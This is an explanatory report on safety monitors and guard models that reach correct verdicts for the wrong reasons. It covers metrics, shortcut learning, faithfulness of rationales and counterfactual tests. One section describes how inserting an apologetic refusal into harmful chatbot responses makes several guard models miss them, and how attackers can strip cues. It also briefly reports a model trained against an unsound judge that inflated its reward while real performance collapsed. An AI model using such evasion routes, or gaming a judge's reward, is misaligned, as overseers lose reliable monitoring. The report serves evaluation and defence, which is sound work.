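# Right answer for the wrong reason in safety classifiers and monitors

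## What it means for a monitor to be right for the wrong reason

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and decides whether to flag them. A company might run one on every message before its chatbot answers, or on the logs of its AI coding agents. Developers usually judge a monitor by whether it flags the harmful cases and lets the rest through. A monitor is right for the wrong reason when its verdict is correct but the basis for that verdict is not. For example, it may flag a harmful message because of a word that is common in harmful messages but unrelated to the harm in this one, or because of a rule that the message does not break. A score that counts only correct verdicts will not reveal this.

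### What monitors read and what they return

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, a well-known family of these models, is prompted to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, a list of violated categories on the second (prompt reproduced in *DynaGuard*, 2025). Newer guard models accept more input. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model that accepts a user's text with an optional image, the assistant's response, and a policy (the written standard the monitor should apply). It returns a safe or unsafe label and, on request, the violated categories and a short trace of reasoning.

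Whether the monitor reads the policy matters here. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a traditional safety classifier never sees the policy. Its developers give it thousands of labelled examples, and it infers the policy from what separates the unsafe ones from the safe ones. It can just as easily learn any other feature that happens to separate them. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the content together and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. *LPG* (2026) defines the same task formally. Given content x and a policy of K numbered rules, the guard model must return a verdict and, when the verdict is "unsafe", the numbers of the rules that x violates. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that also names the rule, although one of its modes returns only the label when the model is confident.

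An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to assess something. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, describe the judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a result, an explanation and feedback. In monitoring, the criteria are the policy, the result is the verdict, and the explanation is what this report calls the stated rationale. The judge in *AgentTrust* (2026), which checks AI agents' actions before they run, must return a risk level, a verdict (allow, warn, block or review), a confidence between 0 and 1, and one or two sentences of reasoning. Judges also review actions after they run. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI had its GPT-5.4 Thinking model review the tool use and internal reasoning in its coding agents' finished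 sessions and send suspicious sessions to people.

An activation probe works differently, because it does not read text. While a language model processes a message, each layer computes a list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind trained to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe turns all the activations X into one score, f(X), adds a constant b, squeezes the sum into the range 0 to 1 with the function σ, and flags the message if

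σ(f(X) + b) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the developers choose. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe costs very little. It also returns nothing except the score: no rule, no quotation, no rationale.

### How developers score them

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 messages, 50 of which break the policy. A monitor flags 60 messages, and 40 of those are real violations.

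| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of violations that the monitor flags | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless messages that it flags | 20 of 950, or 2.1% |
| Precision | share of flagged messages that are violations | 40 of 60, or 67% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are correct | 970 of 1,000, or 97% |
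| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of harmless messages let through | 89% |

Accuracy overstates how well a monitor works when violations are rare. A monitor that never flagged anything would have 95% accuracy on this test set but only 50% balanced accuracy, the same as random guessing.

Average precision suits monitors that give a score instead of a yes or no. Scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* calculates it as the sum of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)Pₙ, where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at each step as the threshold is lowered. Each precision is therefore weighted by the recall gained at that step. If a monitor ranks four messages in the order violation, violation, harmless, violation, the sum is 1/3 + 1/3 + 0 + (1/3 × 3/4), or about 0.92, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

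Developers choose among these measures based on which error they want more to avoid. Singh and colleagues rely mainly on F1 for the unsafe class. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold using a weighted mix of false positives and false negatives, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Every measure compares a verdict or a score with a label. Even *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), whose guard model predicts a policy category along with each verdict, reports F1 and the two error rates as its headline results.

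### One message and four monitors

A neighbourhood forum has a policy of three rules:

1. No threats of violence.
2. No publishing a private person's home address or phone number.
3. No advertising of goods or services.

A member posts this:

> It's day nine without heating, and my landlord won't answer the phone. His name is Martin Hale and he lives at 14 Alder Road. Can anyone recommend a plumber?

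The post breaks only rule 2, in its second sentence. Rule 3 is a distractor rule, which *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines as a rule that is close to the topic but that nothing in the text triggers. The post doesn't trigger rule 3 because the member is asking for a tradesman and doesn't advertise anything.

Four monitors all return "unsafe" for the post. The sound monitor cites rule 2 and quotes the sentence with the address. The misfiling monitor also reacts to the address, but treats publishing it as a threat and cites rule 1. The misquoting monitor cites rule 2 but quotes the harmless sentence about the heating. The shortcut monitor cites rule 2 and quotes the address, like the sound monitor. However, angry posts about landlords nearly always contained an address in its training data, and it learned to detect angry posts about landlords. It therefore still flags the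 post when the sentence with the address is removed.

| Monitor | Rule it names | Sentence it quotes | Verdict without the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | second (address) | safe |
| Misfiling | **1** | second (address) | safe |
| Misquoting | 2 | **first (heating)** | safe |
| Shortcut | 2 | second (address) | **unsafe** |

On recall, precision or any other verdict-level measure, this post earns all four the same credit.

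### Three things "the reason" can mean

The bold cells fall in three different columns because people use "the reason" for three different things.

A tester can check the rule a monitor names by comparing it with the rule that human annotators say the post breaks. Zhang and colleagues score guard models this way, asking for every violated rule instead of a safe or unsafe label. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a partial version of this check, in which OpenAI gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the labels for all of them are correct. If the forum had written its three rules as three policies, the misfiling monitor would fail this test.

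Reviewers can also check the evidence a monitor points to, meaning the passage, image region or step it picks out as the violation. This requires annotators to mark the right evidence beforehand, which is more work than labelling a post unsafe.

The last sense of "reason" is what the verdict depends on. This is a fact about what the monitor would do with other posts, so a tester can't find it by reading one output. The tester has to run a counterfactual test, which means changing one thing and checking whether the verdict changes as it should. This is also the only sense of "reason" that applies to every monitor, including a probe that outputs only a number.

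Deleting a sentence is the crudest version of such a test, because it changes the post's length and flow as well as its content. It would be better to replace the address with something harmless of the same shape, such as "he lives two towns away". *HaloGuard 1.0* builds training data on this principle, pairing each kind of harmful prompt with a benign one that keeps the topic and vocabulary and changes only the intent or framing. Even a monitor that passes the deletion test may have learned something cruder than rule 2, such as flagging any street address. Giving it a post with the address of a hardware shop would check for this. The deletion test also works only if the post breaks just one rule. If the member had threatened the landlord as well, a good monitor should still flag the post after the address is removed. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined, meaning that each of several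 reasons would be enough for the verdict on its own.

### Verdict and reason, each right or wrong

Taking "reason" in the sense of what the verdict depends on, there are four possibilities.

| | Right reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | The monitor flags the post because it gives out a home address. | The monitor flags the post because a tenant is complaining about a landlord. |
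| **Wrong verdict** | The address raises the monitor's score, but not quite to the threshold, and the post goes through. | The monitor flags a complaint about a landlord that contains no address. |

Verdict-level scoring totals each row and ignores the columns, which loses information in both rows. In the bottom row, a lower threshold might fix a monitor that responds to the address but narrowly misses. It won't fix a monitor that responds to angry tenants, because no threshold will make that monitor detect addresses.

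The two cells on the right both describe the shortcut monitor. It does the same thing in each, and the post determines which cell it falls in. Its score therefore depends a good deal on the test set. If every complaint about a landlord in the test set includes an address, the monitor has no false positives there. If half of them do, the false positive rate starts to reveal the shortcut.

A monitor's place in the table also depends on what "reason" means. The misquoting monitor belongs at the top left if "reason" means dependence and at the top right if it means evidence, so calling a monitor "right for the wrong reason" doesn't identify what has gone wrong unless we specify the sense.

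### History: shortcuts before safety monitors

This concern predates guard models. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, called a model right for the right reasons only if the implicit rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. Their motivating case was a model of hospital readmission among pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the data had received better care. They also created the problem deliberately by putting a grey patch in a corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. The network's accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in testing, compared with 96% in testing for a network trained and tested on the ordinary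 images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the standard account of the general phenomenon, defining a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under different conditions. For example, one network recognises cows on grass but misses them elsewhere. Another appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had largely learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. In their own toy experiment, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. A network trained on these pictures scored well on new ones with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues point out that shape, position and the number of white pixels all solve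 the original task, so no test on data of the same kind can show which of them the network uses.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A monitor's written rationale may not reflect how it reached its decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a component that learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions will produce convincing text, but there is no guarantee that the text describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it, as a judge might when considering a prediction of reoffending.

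The shortcut monitor's rationale is unfaithful but convincing. It cites the right rule and the right sentence, so a moderator would accept it immediately. The misquoting monitor's rationale is also unfaithful, but it looks wrong. Anyone choosing between the two monitors by their rationales would pick the shortcut monitor, even though only the misquoting monitor's verdict depends on the address.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people cannot see whether the explanation matches the model's process. If they could, they would not need the explanation. Reference answers written by people have the same defect. Comparing a monitor's quotation with the passage that annotators marked shows whether the monitor points to the right place, which is useful to know, but it does not measure faithfulness.

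Erasure does help test whether an explanation is faithful. Removing the part of the input identified as decisive in the explanation should change the decision, and keeping only that part should preserve it. The shortcut monitor fails this test when the address is removed and its verdict stays the same. A weakness of erasure is that it treats the parts of the input as if they contributed independently, which is often untrue in moderation. For example, a name in one message and an address in another can each be harmless but together identify where someone lives.

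Language models write text in order, so a monitor's written reasoning can shape its verdict only if the reasoning comes first. The format in *AgentTrust* puts the verdict first, so if the judge fills in the fields in order, the verdict cannot have come from the written explanation. The reasoning mode that Singh and colleagues describe puts the reasoning trace first, which makes it possible, but not certain, that the trace shapes the verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its safeguard models can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy they were given.

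A faithful rationale can still give a bad reason. If the shortcut monitor wrote "flagged because a tenant is complaining about a landlord", its rationale would be entirely faithful, and the forum's staff would know at once that the monitor was bad. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise notes that plausibility concerns only whether an explanation is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct.

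Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would be perfectly faithful, because explanations lose information by simplifying. They proposed treating faithfulness as a degree that might vary with the model, the task, or the region of inputs. For example, a monitor's rationales could be reliable for home addresses but useless for veiled threats. The degree of faithfulness remains difficult to measure because, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on proxies with different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

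## When the reason matters if the verdict is correct

When the shortcut monitor hides the post about the broken heating, Martin Hale's address stays private, and it makes no difference to him that the monitor was reacting to the tenant's anger. If the monitor's reason matters, it is mostly because it affects how the monitor handles other posts, and most of the theory is about which posts are affected.

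### Good on average, bad in one group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided data into groups, one for each combination of a label and an attribute that tends to accompany the label without bearing on it. Suppose group g makes up a share p_g of the data, and the model gets a share R_g of that group wrong. The average risk is then

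R_avg = Σ p_g R_g,

and the worst-group risk is the largest R_g. A small group has a small p_g, so a model can fail it completely and barely move the average.

On the forum, the label is whether a post gives out a private address, and the attribute is whether it complains about a landlord. A hypothetical monitor checks 1,000 posts and flags every complaint about a landlord and nothing else.

| | Gives an address | Gives no address |
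|---|---|---|
| **Complains about a landlord** | 90 posts, all correct | 10 posts, all wrong |
| **Doesn't complain** | 10 posts, all wrong | 890 posts, all correct |

This monitor has 98% accuracy, 90% recall and a 1.1% false positive rate, but it has learned nothing about addresses, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Trained networks show a milder version of the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. They trained another network to minimise error on the worst combination, with a strong penalty to stop it from fitting its training data perfectly. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 84.6%, while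 the average fell only to 96.6%, so the network hadn't needed the background to do well.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found a similar gap in a task much closer to monitoring. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise toxic comments, and grouped the comments by label and by which of eight demographic identities they mentioned. Average accuracy was 92.6%, but accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. Guard models are now far larger than BERT, so the size of the gap may not carry over. However, better pretraining didn't close the gap in this experiment. RoBERTa, BERT's stronger successor, had a lower worst-group accuracy of 55.7%.

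Worst-group accuracy is limited because somebody has to think of the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava automate this step by having a language model propose surface features as small programs, then checking which features correlate with a label. But a pattern in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. In their experiments on whether one sentence contradicts another, pairs with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other had ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on that pattern.

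### Equal scores, different models

Two monitors can also get the same score on the same test while relying on a cue to different degrees. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (unseen data of the same kind as the training data). Which of these models the developers get depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed.

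D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On the ordinary test, all 50 scored about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers also made 100 versions of BERT that rated how similar two sentences were. The ratings of all 100 versions correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman, to see how closely each model's gender associations followed the real share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer with only the ordinary test scores would have had no way to choose among these models.

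D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves a model's score on the data. One skin-cancer classifier relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The model that scores best on those images has to use the ink, so retraining with another seed won't help and the developers need different data. In an underspecified pipeline, a sound model may already be among the candidates, and the developers need a test that can identify it.

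Training several copies of a model and letting them vote may not avoid the choice, because the copies can share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of two LLM judges that differed only in their training seed correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so the second copy added much less than an independent judge would have.

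The closest evidence for LLM judges comes from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two judges that pick the better of two responses and explain why. The judges' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. But one judge gave an unsound rationale for 20% to 40% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, and the other for 37% to 62%. Lai and colleagues then used each judge's verdicts as the reward for training a smaller model. The model trained with the sounder judge kept improving. The other model's reward also kept rising, but its performance on outside tests collapsed.

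This comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two judges, which also differ in size and training, and another language model wrote the reference rationales and graded the judges against them. Lai and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that a model in training learns to produce more of whatever cue the judge rewards. If that is right, a judge's reasons matter more when something is optimising against its verdicts.

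### How a cue can reverse a ranking

Suppose two monitors are tested on the same 1,000 violations. Monitor A flags 900, a recall of 0.90, and monitor B flags 850, a recall of 0.85. A developer would choose A based on recall alone, but 30% of A's correct flags depend on a cue, compared with 5% of B's. Assume that each monitor misses those violations whenever the cue is absent.

Let r be a monitor's recall in testing, s the share of its correct flags that rest on the cue, and q the share of those cases in which the cue still appears once the monitor is in use. Then

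recall in use = r × (1 − s × (1 − q)).

If the cue appears in only a third of those cases, A keeps the 630 flags that didn't depend on the cue and a third of the other 270, for a total of 720. B keeps about 822, so the ranking reverses.

| Share of cue-dependent cases in which the cue still appears | A's recall | B's recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 78% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| A third | 0.72 | 0.82 |
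| None | 0.63 | 0.81 |

If the cue stays reliable, A keeps catching 50 more violations per 1,000 than B, and a developer who chose B for its better reasons would let those 50 through. A catches more than B as long as the cue appears in more than about 78% of the cases that depend on it.

The test score contains neither s nor q. Testers can measure s by removing the cue from cases a monitor correctly flagged, leaving the violation in place, and counting the flags that disappear. Measuring s matters because the assumption above can be too harsh on A. If A would have flagged some of the violations without the cue, those flags shouldn't count towards s.

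Nobody can measure q in advance, because it depends on who will be writing in future and how they will write. Ordinary users have no reason to drop a cue, so q may fall slowly or not at all. Someone trying to get past the monitor has a reason to find the cue and remove it, so q may be close to zero for their messages. The same recall of 0.90 therefore deserves less trust in a monitor that faces attackers.

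### Would the monitor have flagged it anyway?

The shortcut monitor lacks what philosophers call sensitivity. Robert Nozick argued in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person wouldn't hold it if it were false. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at noon and concludes that it's noon is right, but would have concluded the same at one o'clock.

Applied to a monitor's flag instead of a belief, the condition is that the monitor would not have flagged the post if there had been no violation. A counterfactual test checks this by comparing the monitor's output on the post with its output on the most similar version that breaks no rule. The shortcut monitor failed such a test because it still flagged the post without the landlord's address.

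Nozick added a second condition, that the person should still hold the belief if it were still true in slightly different circumstances. A monitor meets this condition if it still flags a violation when the surrounding context changes. If the member had given out the address in a cheerful post about a street party, the sound monitor would still flag it and the shortcut monitor probably wouldn't. In the recall example, A fails this condition because it stops flagging posts that are still violations. A monitor that fails the sensitivity condition produces false positives instead.

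Tests of this form, which D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive evaluations, can find a dependence that hardly affects accuracy. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on factual questions that carried a tag resembling a web-index reference, and on maths problems without the tag. They then gave the agent new school maths problems with and without the tag. The agent ran a web search on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it, although searching was no use for either. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so scoring only the answers would have shown a difference of 1.4 points.

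It's often hard to decide what counts as the most similar post without the violation. Ravuru and Srivastava have the opposite problem, which is to remove a cue while keeping the meaning. In their method, one language model makes a minimal edit, a program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model confirms that the correct label still applies. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label. But Ravuru and Srivastava point out that an edit can't hold every other property of the text fixed. Testers can avoid editing the post by removing the rule from the policy instead and checking whether the flag goes away.

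### A blocked harm is blocked

Some people will think a monitor's reasons don't matter, because its purpose is to stop harmful content and it still does that when it blocks a harmful message for a bad reason.

If a monitor's verdict on a single message is correct, the reason for it doesn't seem to matter. Nor does it matter for a stream of messages that keeps resembling the test set, because recall on the test set then predicts recall in use whatever the monitor relies on. The reason does matter when developers treat past verdicts as evidence about different messages, which they do every time they move a monitor to a new product or leave it running for another year. They could wait and see whether recall drops, but missed violations raise no alarm, so someone has to keep labelling samples of the messages the monitor let through to notice the drop.

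The objection also fails when people use the reason. A member whose post disappears may want to fix it and post again. If the monitor names the wrong rule, or only one of the rules that the post breaks, the member will fix the wrong thing or too little.

### A reliable cue is evidence

A stronger objection is that the shortcut monitor's reason isn't bad at all. If complaints about landlords nearly always contain an address, a complaint is evidence of an address, and people rely on evidence like that all the time. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues note that the doctors in the skin-cancer example may have known things the photograph didn't show, so the ink in the images carried real information about the lesion. But the classifier was meant to help make the diagnosis, and in use there would be no ink yet.

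Not every predictive feature is a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava's method found ten strongly predictive verbal features in each of two film review datasets. Thirteen of the twenty were common enough to test, and removing them while preserving the sentiment had no significant effect on BERT's predictions. Words of praise and contempt predict a review's sentiment because reviewers use them to express it.

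Suppressing a cue can also do damage. One of the debiased toxicity classifiers in *UNMASK* was tested on comments mentioning eight identities, including religions and sexualities. For every identity, it wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments than a comparison model but missed more toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava think it had suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more heavily.

Whether relying on a cue is acceptable depends on q and on who is harmed by the mistakes, so I would not call it wrong in itself.

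The forum could reasonably let its monitor rely on complaints about landlords if its members keep writing as they always have. A company screening for cyberattacks should be much warier of such cues, because attackers can change their wording.

### When several rules apply at once

More than one rule can justify the same verdict, as in a version of the tenant's post that also threatens the landlord. Asking for "the correct rule" in such an overdetermined case wrongly assumes that there is only one.

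| What remains in the post | Sound monitor's verdict |
|---|---|
| Threat and address | unsafe |
| Address only | unsafe |
| Threat only | unsafe |
| Neither | safe |

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) defines two scores for each factor in an input. A factor's necessity is the share of repeated trials in which changing that factor alone changes the output. Its sufficiency is the share in which the output stays the same when the tester keeps that factor and removes the other changeable ones. In the table, the threat and the address each have a necessity of zero and a sufficiency of one.

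*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) states the general result that under overdetermination, "every single factor has necessity zero". The paper is about explanations for people whose applications a rule system has denied. In one example, a family applies for US public housing with assets above the limit and a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it is denied again because of the home.

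A reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the denial. A change can reverse the decision only if it alters a fact in every reason, so fixing one reason works only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. Arunkumar V checked this in seven rule systems. In six of them, at least 95% of the denials with several reasons could not be reversed by fixing only one. In the seventh, the reasons all shared a fact about the person's role, and fixing any one of them worked. A content policy that forbids a post for breaking any one rule has the same structure, so the result should carry over to monitors.

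It also limits what a tester learns by checking the named rule. GPT-6 Luna rated explanations of denials that had several reasons. Its ratings of whether the reasons were correct barely distinguished explanations that could lead to approval from those that couldn't (0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its ratings of whether acting on the explanation would work scored 0.97.

Testers can respond by accepting any rule that the post breaks. This is fair to the monitor, but it won't reveal a monitor that can recognise threats but not addresses. Removing all the violations together restores the sensitivity test, because Nozick's condition concerns what would happen if there were no violation, and a post that still contains a threat still has one. With them gone, the shortcut monitor would still flag the complaint. Keeping one violation at a time shows whether the monitor can recognise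 each of them, but requires more edits.

People sometimes disagree about which rule applies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared models applying the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When two models reached the same decision, they tended to cite similar rules. When they disagreed, their citations diverged, and raters often disagreed about which model had better support in the policy. The raters' agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An answer key with one rule per post would hide that disagreement and mark some defensible answers wrong.

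### How courts treat right results with wrong reasons

US law treats a right result with a wrong reason differently depending on who made the decision. An appeal court must affirm a lower court's correct result even if the reason given was wrong. But a court can uphold a federal agency's order only on the grounds that the agency relied on. The U.S. Supreme Court stated both rules in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943).

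The case concerned managers who had bought preferred stock while their company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered them to surrender it at cost plus interest, relying on principles of fairness from earlier court decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court held that those principles didn't support the order. The SEC reconsidered and imposed the same requirement, this time based on its own judgement under the statute, as the law required. The Court upheld the new order in 1947.

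That judgement separates the two rules. An appeal court can replace a bad legal reason with a good one because it can answer questions of law itself, but it can't make a policy choice that Congress left to an agency. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a Yale Law Journal article, argues that the Chenery rule therefore reflects more than distrust of agency lawyers.

The comparison is limited because a monitor has no legal authority of its own, but some verdicts do resemble the appeal case. If a moderator can open the post, find the address and confirm that it breaks rule 2, the moderator's reason replaces the monitor's. Other verdicts, such as whether an agent's session looks suspicious enough to stop, depend on a judgement that nobody else will make, so the monitor's reason is the only one available. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) makes the related argument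 that decisions which would have gone the other way under a different random seed follow from no rule, and so deny users due process. Laws that require platforms to explain their decisions to users raise the same concern.

Courts excuse some agency errors as harmless. In 2025 the Supreme Court considered the US Food and Drug Administration's refusal to authorise certain flavoured e-cigarettes. The agency had failed to consider the applicants' marketing plans, as SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* records, and argued that this made no difference. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) reports that the Court sent that question back to the lower court with little guidance. The article adds that the Court indicated an agency may not need to reconsider a decision when the error had no bearing on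 it, but that showing the agency would have reached the same result isn't always enough.

The misquoting and shortcut monitors differ in much the same way. The misquoting monitor's verdict depended on the address, so its error didn't affect the outcome. The shortcut monitor's verdict was based entirely on its error, even though a careful moderator would also have hidden the post.

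## Experiments that insert irrelevant cues into what a monitor reads

Deleting the address from the tenant's post shows whether a monitor's verdict depends on the violation. Testers can also leave the violation in place and add something irrelevant, such as a friendly closing line. The post still breaks rule 2, so if a monitor flagged the original but lets the new version through, the closing line changed the verdict. This checks Nozick's second condition, that a monitor should keep flagging a violation when its surroundings change.

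Testers record a monitor's verdicts on labelled examples, insert the same cue into each one, and count the verdicts that change. They also need to repeat the test with a neutral sentence in place of the cue, because any extra text can change a verdict. Comparing the two counts shows how much of the change comes from the cue itself. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that attaching harmless Wikipedia articles to users' questions made guard models more likely to answer "safe", which removed some false alarms but also made the models miss some unsafe questions.

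### Refusals that hide harmful content

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested guard models that classify a chatbot's responses by inserting refusals as the irrelevant cue.

The researchers started with the training data. Training a guard requires both harmful and harmless responses to harmful prompts. Developers often get the harmless ones from a safety-trained model, which mostly refuses, and the harmful ones from a model without safety training. They counted the results of this practice in two widely used datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train.

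| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | **0** | **114** |
| No refusal, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A classifier that detected only refusals, not harm, would correctly label 89% of these WildGuardMix responses and 93% of those in GR-Train. It would fail on a response that refuses in its first sentence and then gives the harmful instructions anyway, but WildGuardMix has no such examples to correct this error.

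The researchers then took the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, the matching test set, and inserted a sentence declining the request. They tried three such sentences, along with three controls: one introducing the answer, one mentioning safety, and one stating an unrelated fact. Their failure rate is

(harmful responses flagged at first, but not after at least one of the three insertions) ÷ (all harmful responses).

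These are the results for nine guards from six families, with the sentence at the start of the response:

| Guard model | Training data | Recall before insertion | Failure rate, refusals | Failure rate, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
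| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2-derived | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The failure rate can't exceed recall, because only responses that a guard flagged at first can count as failures. WildGuard-7B flagged 190 of the 282 responses at first, and adding a refusal reversed about 106 of those verdicts, or 56%. At the other extreme, the two Aegis2-derived guards failed almost as often with the controls as with refusals, so the refusals themselves had little effect on them.

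On a second test set, adding a refusal to the end of a response also made Llama Guard 3 1B miss 39.1% of harmful responses. It had caught only 48.7% without the refusal, so it lost four-fifths of its correct flags. However, Feng and colleagues report controls only for refusals at the start, and some of this loss may come from adding any final sentence, whether or not it is a refusal.

In the three guard families with two model sizes, the smaller model had the higher failure rate in 16 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 6 to 7 points. Fuller refusals caused more failures. With WildGuard-7B, the failure rate was 7% for an apology alone, 21% for a plain refusal, and 38% for an apologetic refusal. A fragment of the refusal that didn't decline anything caused no failures.

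One explanation is that the guards misclassified the whole response as a refusal. Five of them also label whether a response is a refusal. When an inserted sentence changed the harm verdict of one of these five, it also changed the refusal label in 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. This error therefore explains some of the failures, but far from all of them.

### What the training data explains

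The lopsided datasets may have caused the shortcut. The guards trained on them were more vulnerable than the two trained on Aegis2 data, whose developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe responses that offer other help, explain the harm or change the subject.

But Feng and colleagues compared finished guards, which differ in much besides their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. GuardReasoner-8B failed less than half as often as WildGuard-7B, although refusals predict the label almost perfectly in both training sets. If the shortcut comes from a lack of harmful responses containing refusals, the Aegis2 additions are also an odd remedy, because they include more kinds of safe response but none of the missing examples. The researchers later cut the failures sharply by switching off some of the guards' internal components, but this doesn't show where the shortcut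 came from. To find out, someone would have to train the same model twice, once on WildGuardMix unchanged and once with refusals added to some of its harmful responses.

How much the shortcut matters in use depends on how often harmful responses contain a refusal. If that share is p, a guard has recall r without the cue, and d is its failure rate with the cue, then

recall in use ≈ r − p × d.

In GR-Train, annotators labelled about 0.55% of the harmful responses as refusals. At that rate, refusals would lower WildGuard-7B's recall by only 0.2 points. If an attacker got the chatbot to include an apologetic refusal in every harmful response, recall would fall from 67% to about 30%, unless the refusals also made the guard catch some responses it had missed.

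### Harmless text with alarming words

A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text because of an alarming word. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, tests for this with what *CourtGuard* (2026) describes as contrastive pairs. Each pair combines an unsafe prompt with a safe one that contains a sensitive word, such as a prompt about killing a computer process.

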